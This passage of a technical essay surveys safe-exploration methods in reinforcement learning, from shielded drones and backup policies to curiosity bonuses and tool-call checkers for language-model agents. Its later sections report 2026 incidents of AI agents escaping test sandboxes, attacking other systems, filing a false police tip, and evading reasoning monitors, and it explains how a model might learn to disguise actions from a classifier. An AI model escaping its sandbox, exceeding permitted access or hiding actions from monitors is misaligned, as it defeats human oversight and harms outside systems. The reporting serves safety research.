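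The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The backup policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five runs, SOOPER earned about twice the backup's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. Repeating the experiment with a backup trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, or roughly ten minutes of driving, gave a similar result. These are the most direct tests in this line of work of a novelty bonus on a physical robot under a safety constraint, though the car could try again after hitting a tyre.

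A good backup policy can help an agent learn faster as well as keep it safe. In one simulated task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. Agents that learned their exploring policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal, but had only a braking manoeuvre as its backup, stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

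### MASE and a rescue that costs nothing

SOOPER must reserve part of its safety budget because its backup policy incurs costs after it takes over. MASE, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this by assuming an *emergency stop*, an action that takes the agent from any state directly back to the start. The agent may use it only when no ordinary action is certifiably safe.

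MASE learns to estimate the cost of each action, with an error bar, and allows an action if its highest plausible cost is within the budget that remains. A drone that has used 9 units of a 10-unit budget could still take an action that costs 1. SOOPER would block that action because the backup policy might need some of the remaining budget. MASE also limits the actual cost of each episode, whereas SOOPER limits the average, so under MASE the agent can't exceed the budget in one episode because it was lucky in others.

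If the agent arrives in a state with no allowed action, it stops and receives a penalty of

−k / Γ

where Γ is now the smallest error bar among the actions in that state and k is a constant. With k = 1, an error bar of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, and one of 0.01 gives a penalty of 100. An agent that stops for lack of knowledge loses little, while one that stops in the face of a well-established danger loses a lot. MASE also goes back over its stored data and recalculates old penalties as the error bars shrink. Once every error bar is at most half the safety margin of the best safe policy, and k is large enough, the policy that earns the most under these penalties is the best safe policy.

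The theoretical version of MASE explores optimistically, choosing the actions with the highest reward that its data still allow. But in the Safety Gym experiments, the agent explored through ordinary randomness in its policy. MASE stayed within a cost limit of 20 in every episode of two navigation tasks, and none of the four other algorithms did. Its final policy earned less reward than theirs, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that conservative error bars caused too many resets for the agent to explore properly.

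Wendl and colleagues object to the assumption that an emergency stop can in effect freeze the system in any state. A robot on a laboratory bench may come close to this if a person is ready to lift it back to the start. A drone in a gust has no action that would freeze it, and even where people can intervene, their help may be expensive.

### SAILR and a backup that only has to be better

SAILR compares the proposed action with what the backup would do in the same state. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, let the backup intervene when

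Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η

where Q now estimates the probability of a violation if the backup takes over after the first action, and η is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, SAILR blocks an action with a 5 per cent risk if the backup's own risk is 2 per cent. If the backup's risk is 60 per cent, SAILR allows an action with a risk of 55 per cent. A backup in that much trouble has little to offer, so the agent may as well look for its own way out. SOOPER would hand control to the backup in the same state, because the total exceeds the budget.

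This comparison also handles the four-step task correctly. The backup has no risk there, so SAILR blocks action B at every step for any tolerance below 0.1. In general, the agent's overall risk is at most the backup's risk from the start plus

(η + e) / (1 − γ)

where e allows for errors in the estimate of Q. The backup therefore has to be safe only from the starting state. But small tolerances add up. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 can add 10 percentage points to the risk.

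SAILR records each intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, so the agent learns to avoid the actions that trigger the backup. If it learns well, the designer can remove the backup after training. This works only if every blocked action has an allowed alternative. In one experiment with a simulated running robot, a simple rule based on the predicted height of one body part prevented all violations during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the rule sometimes blocked every action. An agent in such a state receives the −1 whatever it does, and the rewards it collects on the way there may outweigh the penalty. Rules that simulated several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe.

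The agents in these experiments explored at random and had far fewer violations than agents trained with standard constrained algorithms. But SAILR's limit on lost reward includes the term

2P / (1 − γ)

where P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger the backup. With γ = 0.99 and P = 5 per cent, this is 10 out of a maximum return of 100. SAILR can use new data to refine its estimate of Q and reduce P, but it has no novelty reward to send the agent where those data are. SOOPER's bonus for expanding does that job.

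### The price of safety when there is no task yet

A constraint could make exploration much slower by keeping the agent away from informative places. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) calculates how many more episodes an agent might need. In *reward-free* learning, the agent first explores without a task, then receives a reward function and has to find a nearly optimal policy without exploring further. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) had used such exploration to solve constrained problems afterwards, but did not constrain the exploration itself.

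Huang and colleagues scale costs so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, and require the expected cost of every exploratory episode to be at most τ. Their algorithm, SWEET, needs a known baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, because an agent that starts with no information can't avoid violations. Suppose τ is 0.10 and the baseline's expected cost is 0.06, so κ is 0.04. In the version for small environments, SWEET runs only the baseline until its estimated cost plus its error bar falls below 0.08. After that, it may run any policy whose estimated cost plus error bar is at most 0.10. Among these, it always picks the policy with the widest error bar, which makes it a curious agent, and it stops exploring when that error bar is narrow enough.

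The final policy may have to deal with any reward, and even with a different constraint, so the agent also has to learn about behaviour that was too dangerous to explore freely. It can do so because the constraint applies to an average. Imagine an unknown policy that might cost the maximum of 1. If the agent ran it in 4 per cent of episodes and the baseline in the rest, the expected cost would be

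0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.06 = 0.0976

which is within the limit. Some single policy visits each state and takes each action exactly as often as this mixture, so SWEET can choose it. The proof uses such mixtures to show that if SWEET is certain enough about the policies it may run, it can't be very uncertain about the others.

Without constraints, the best methods need a number of episodes of the order of HS²A/ε², where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε the permitted shortfall in reward. With safe exploration and no constraint on the final policy, the bound becomes

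HS²A/Δ² · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where Δ is the gap between τ and the cost of the safest possible policy. The numbers of states, actions and steps enter as before, and so does ε, which is why Huang and colleagues say that safety costs nearly nothing. But Δ can be small. Suppose the safest policy costs 0.02, so that Δ is 0.08, and let ε be 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds compare as follows.

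| Constraint | Episodes, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| During exploration only | 166 |
| During exploration, and a different one with the same gap afterwards | About 24,000 |

These are upper limits, and the actual number of extra samples needed may be far lower. But they show that "nearly no additional" describes how that number grows with the size of the problem, and that an engineer with a tight constraint could still have to wait a long time.

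The result also requires a constraint that allows a small amount of danger. If a cost of 1 represents a crash, a limit of 0.10 allows a crash in one episode in ten. With a limit of zero, no baseline can have a margin κ above zero, so the agent can't mix in any dangerous behaviour and the theorem no longer applies.

### When the backup or the simulation is wrong

A backup policy has usually proved safe only in familiar places, but curiosity takes the agent to unfamiliar ones. Suppose the drone's backup is to turn round and fly home. This works near the depot, but at the far edge of town a headwind could drain the battery on the way back. SOOPER should call the backup in time, because the long flight home through unfamiliar air would add a penalty at every step and push Q over the budget. But if the networks all make the same error about wind at the edge of town, σ would be too small and SOOPER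 would call the backup too late.

This can become harder to detect as the exploring policy improves. The policy learns to avoid triggering the backup, so the agent collects less and less data on what the backup's actions do in the places it now visits. A race car that has learned to corner fast may have few records of braking hard at that speed. The uncertainty bonus doesn't necessarily fill the gap, because it rewards the exploring policy's own actions and ends when the backup takes over.

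An error in the simulation can affect both the plan and the safety check. A policy trained in a simulation tends to exploit errors that increase its reward. For example, the simulation might show an open gap between two buildings where there is really a glass wall. SOOPER would compute Q from the same model, so its safety check would also treat the gap as safe. The drone might fly there for the predicted reward even after its curiosity bonus had faded. An independent map of the buildings, or a shield built from one, would not contain the same error.

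The account of real costs gives some protection because it does not depend on the model. In the no-fly zone example, suppose the drone had accumulated a cost of 4 and expected the next step to add 1, but it added 4. The account would show 8 instead of 5, and the backup would take over at once. The way out would still add 4, bringing the total to 12. The account can therefore limit a mistake that unfolds over many steps, but the backup cannot help if the first sign of the mistake is a collision with the glass wall.

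## Exploration and safety limits in the training of language-model agents

A race car's simulation has to predict only a few variables, but a language model that works on a computer acts in a world with vastly more. Such a model can also learn by reinforcement. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and its policy gives a probability for every possible token. Many models also have tools, so a computer runs some of the text they write as commands. The delivery drone had four actions in each cell, whereas a model with a command line can write any program. This makes it harder to define what is novel for the agent, and even harder to calculate what is unsafe.

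### A curiosity bonus for solving maths problems

Counting visits doesn't work for long written answers, because hardly any two are identical. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried sorting similar answers into groups and counting those, but most answers landed in the same or neighbouring groups. Prediction-error bonuses need extra networks, which add a lot of complexity at the scale of a language model, as *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points out. Dai and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the model already computes. For an answer o of T tokens to a question q, the bonus is

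B = −(1/T) · Σₜ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

It is large when the model considered its own answer unlikely. If r is the reward for correctness, the total reward is

r + ω · min( |r|/κ, α · B )

where ω is a weight that falls during training, α sets the scale and κ caps the bonus at a fraction of r. The table shows the effect for ω = 1, α = 0.5 and κ = 4, if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1.

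| Answer | Typical probability per token | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Right, unusual | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.9 | −0.95 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.5 | −0.75 |

Without the cap, an incoherent wrong answer with B = 6 would score −1 + 3 = 2, more than any right answer in the table. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) criticises the bonus for this reason.

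However, the cap has a gap that follows from the formulas of GRPO, one of the two training algorithms that Dai and colleagues used. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a group consists of the two wrong answers in the table, their rewards of −0.95 and −0.75 become −1 and +1. The algorithm reinforces the unusual wrong answer as strongly as it would a right answer paired with a wrong one. If r penalized safety violations, an agent whose attempts all broke the constraint would learn to prefer the most unusual violation. Scoring failures as 0 instead of −1 would close the gap, because the cap would then be 0 too.

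Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of maths problems. The bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. When the model had 16 attempts at each problem from a 2024 school competition, the share it solved at least once rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent, or about two more problems out of 30. The gain depended on letting the bonus fade. With a constant ω, average accuracy stayed at 48.2 per cent. The best schedule kept ω high at first and then cut it abruptly.

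The model had no tools, so an unusual answer could do no damage. The bonus also measures how unusual the model's words are, whereas the drone's curiosity is about how the world responds. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) proposes reserving the word "curiosity" for agents that keep a predictive model of their surroundings, improve it through interaction and use it to choose actions. The paper argues that, by this standard, current language-model agents explore by random sampling.

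### Penalizing repetition in agents with tools

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that act over many steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agents in these environments often get stuck, for example by repeating an invalid command until they run out of steps. A strong novelty reward might prevent this but could also distract the agent from its task. Dupty and colleagues therefore subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever an observation repeated within an episode, and added nothing for new observations.

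If every invalid command produces the same error message, the agent receives a penalty for each one after the first, even if it tries a different invalid command every time. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer invalid and repeated actions than earlier methods.

The same mechanism might help keep blocked actions from staying novel forever. If a safety check answered every forbidden command with the same refusal, the agent would lose reward for each refusal after the first. But if each refusal came with a different explanation, an agent that checks only for exact text matches would treat every refusal as new and lose no reward. The penalty also doesn't depend on how dangerous an action is, so an agent can avoid it by opening an unread file in either a forbidden or a permitted folder.

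Current agents may not be very curious without such incentives. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that agents often discover relevant information but don't act on it. In one test, the researchers placed solutions in the agents' environment. When they gave one model a tool for editing files, it became 14 to 48 per cent less likely to look into a solution it had discovered.

### No model from which to compute a shield

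To compute a shield, a designer needs to know which states each action can lead to. The largest Pac-Man maze has about 10¹² states, but a single kilobyte of storage can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents, and an operating system manages many millions of kilobytes. Most of the relevant state on the internet is on other people's machines, which the agent can't inspect and the owners can change at any time. No complete model of an operating system or of the internet exists, so a designer can't search backwards from a harmful outcome as the drone's shield does.

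Developers train language models without a model of how the environment changes. Learning a safety model from data doesn't solve this problem, since even the interval methods need a complete list of possible outcomes. The problem also limits intrinsic rewards. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026), which rewards a model for learning to use a zoom tool, rules out applying empowerment directly for this reason.

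Even tracking only a few facts, such as whether a command opens a network connection, is difficult when an agent can write and run its own programs. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever open a connection. A checker therefore has to reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. The alternative is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to block the connection whatever the program does. A sandbox does not need to predict the agent's behaviour, but it works only if it has no flaws that let a connection through.

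### Checking tool calls against written rules

Several systems check each tool call before it runs. In *ActGov* (2026), a monitor reduces the proposed call to a short record and checks it against formally verified policies. The tool runs only if the verdict is "allow", and the same record and policies always produce the same verdict. This gives firm control over which calls go through, but verifying a policy can't establish what an outside system will do with a permitted call.

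The monitor also doesn't examine the agent's whole history. *PolicyGuard* (2026) explains that if the same call is right after one conversation and wrong after another, a checker given only the call must get some cases wrong. For example, paying a refund may be right only if the customer has cancelled an order. ActGov's record must therefore include the facts that distinguish such cases.

PolicyGuard's checker reads the full conversation, but it is a language model, so its verdicts come without proof. It also lets read-only calls through unchecked, which saves computing time. But a curious agent explores largely by reading, and even a request for a web page sends information to another computer.

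*NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into rules and describes the result as "statically verified". The verification compares each rule with the published list of tools and their arguments, which takes milliseconds and doesn't involve a theorem prover. In an airline test, it repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules. Some of these referred to arguments that the tool didn't accept, and would have blocked the tool permanently. The check can detect rules that cannot work, but not rules that misstate the policy.

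How well the rules protect an agent has to be measured. In tests with a workplace messaging tool, repairing one rule reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. Much of the safety therefore came from the agent's failure to complete most of its work.

Rules can also have gaps. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks calls with logical rules, warns that a deterministic check is not necessarily correct and that its rules are not a proof of completeness over all tools. In a case from July 2026, Anthropic had one of its Claude models invent and carry out sample tasks on web pages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The instructions had forbidden several sensitive actions but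 had not mentioned submitting forms, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026).

### Agents that left their permitted scope in 2026

More serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. In July, agents from OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, also took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access.

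Nobody has shown that a curiosity reward caused any of these incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic found that its models pursued no goal beyond the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop the task. It also found that the models tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet, but it could not trace this to a single cause in their training.

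In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic suspects that training environments which reward cheating can contribute to models breaking out of their sandboxes and attacking other systems. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments with such flaws. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same tests. The experiment suggests that a badly designed task reward can be enough to produce this behaviour.

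Anthropic says that cybersecurity evaluations favour "persistence and creativity in probing their surroundings". An agent can therefore explore beyond its limits simply because exploring helps it finish a task. Removing a novelty bonus would not remove that incentive, so the limits have to hold whether the agent is exploring for novelty or to finish a task.

### Safety cases for a policy that does not exist yet

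After the incidents, Anthropic paused some tests and training, and built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier works as a post-shield, but it relies on learned judgement and has no formal model from which safety guarantees could be proved.

For training, Anthropic modified the classifier so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. Calzolari and colleagues penalized their robot for triggering its safety filter, but that filter checked the robot's move against a map, so the robot could avoid the penalty only by choosing a feasible move. A language model that loses reward whenever a classifier catches it could instead learn to disguise the action. In a later assessment, Anthropic found a related weakness in its after-the-fact monitors, which read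 the model's reasoning. They would have missed the most serious of the incidents because they relied on the model's claim that its environment was simulated. The new blocking classifiers caught such behaviour reliably. In October, Anthropic restricted internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked, according to Exame.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Under its new rules, staff should pause the affected activity if they cannot rule out a likely serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models use.

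In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment, but OpenAI says it is still building towards that standard. Under the guidelines, according to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), a second staff member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

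A safety case is weaker than formal verification. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

The document also has to cover policies that the model has not learned yet. The most dependable evidence therefore concerns safeguards that work whatever policy the model learns, such as a permanent shield. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) follows this reasoning. OpenAI relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and it considers training without live internet access to be the responsible approach. It tests its sandboxes by having its strongest models try to escape. This is a form of falsification, which can reveal a hole but cannot prove that there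 is none.

### Creativity against control

A broader argument holds that the conflict between exploration and safety will not disappear with better engineering. It concerns *open-ended* systems, which keep producing new things without a final goal. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, define them through an observer who tries to predict what comes next. Let L(t, k) be the observer's expected error about the system's k-th product after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t < k, there is a later product m > k with

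L(t, m) > L(t, k)

so an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. The products must also be learnable, which means that the error about a future product falls as the observer sees more of the earlier ones. This excludes mere noise.

Designers sometimes leave out clear goals and limits so that a system can find solutions nobody thought to ask for. Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can then know in advance whether its future products will be safe. A system that makes scientific discoveries might produce the recipe for a dangerous virus. Clear goals and limits would make the system more predictable, but any guidance may become outdated as the system gains abilities. Researchers have discussed this tension between creativity and control since at least 2020. Sheth and colleagues add that a designer can't have safety, novelty and speed all at once.

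*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the same case about agents that modify themselves or work on long research projects. It argues that existing safety frameworks alone are unlikely to be enough. Its abstract repeats much of the wording of Sheth and colleagues, so it is probably a later version of their paper and not independent support.

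Unpredictable behaviour is not necessarily unsafe. A drone behind a worst-case shield may take a route nobody can predict, but it never hits the building if the model is correct. It will run out of new cells to visit, though. An open-ended system can't stay within a small set of familiar states, and the argument is strongest where nobody can say beforehand which new products would be dangerous. The claim about safety, novelty and speed is a plausible but unproven generalization. In one of ActSafe's tasks, the safety constraint made exploration faster by keeping the agent away from irrelevant states.

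Sheth and colleagues' definition of open-endedness also excludes most of today's training, because it covers language-model agents and reinforcement learning only if they keep generating novelty. A model that practises on a fixed set of maths problems with a fading bonus, for example, does not qualify.

The best reply is in Sheth and colleagues' own paper. Language models have learned from human writing what people find interesting and desirable, so they can steer an open-ended search towards useful results. But interest is a poor guide to safety, since many biologists would find a new virus interesting. The model would also have to judge well in situations unlike any in its training. In Anthropic's incidents, models judging whether they were on the real internet were biased towards conclusions that let them carry on with the task.
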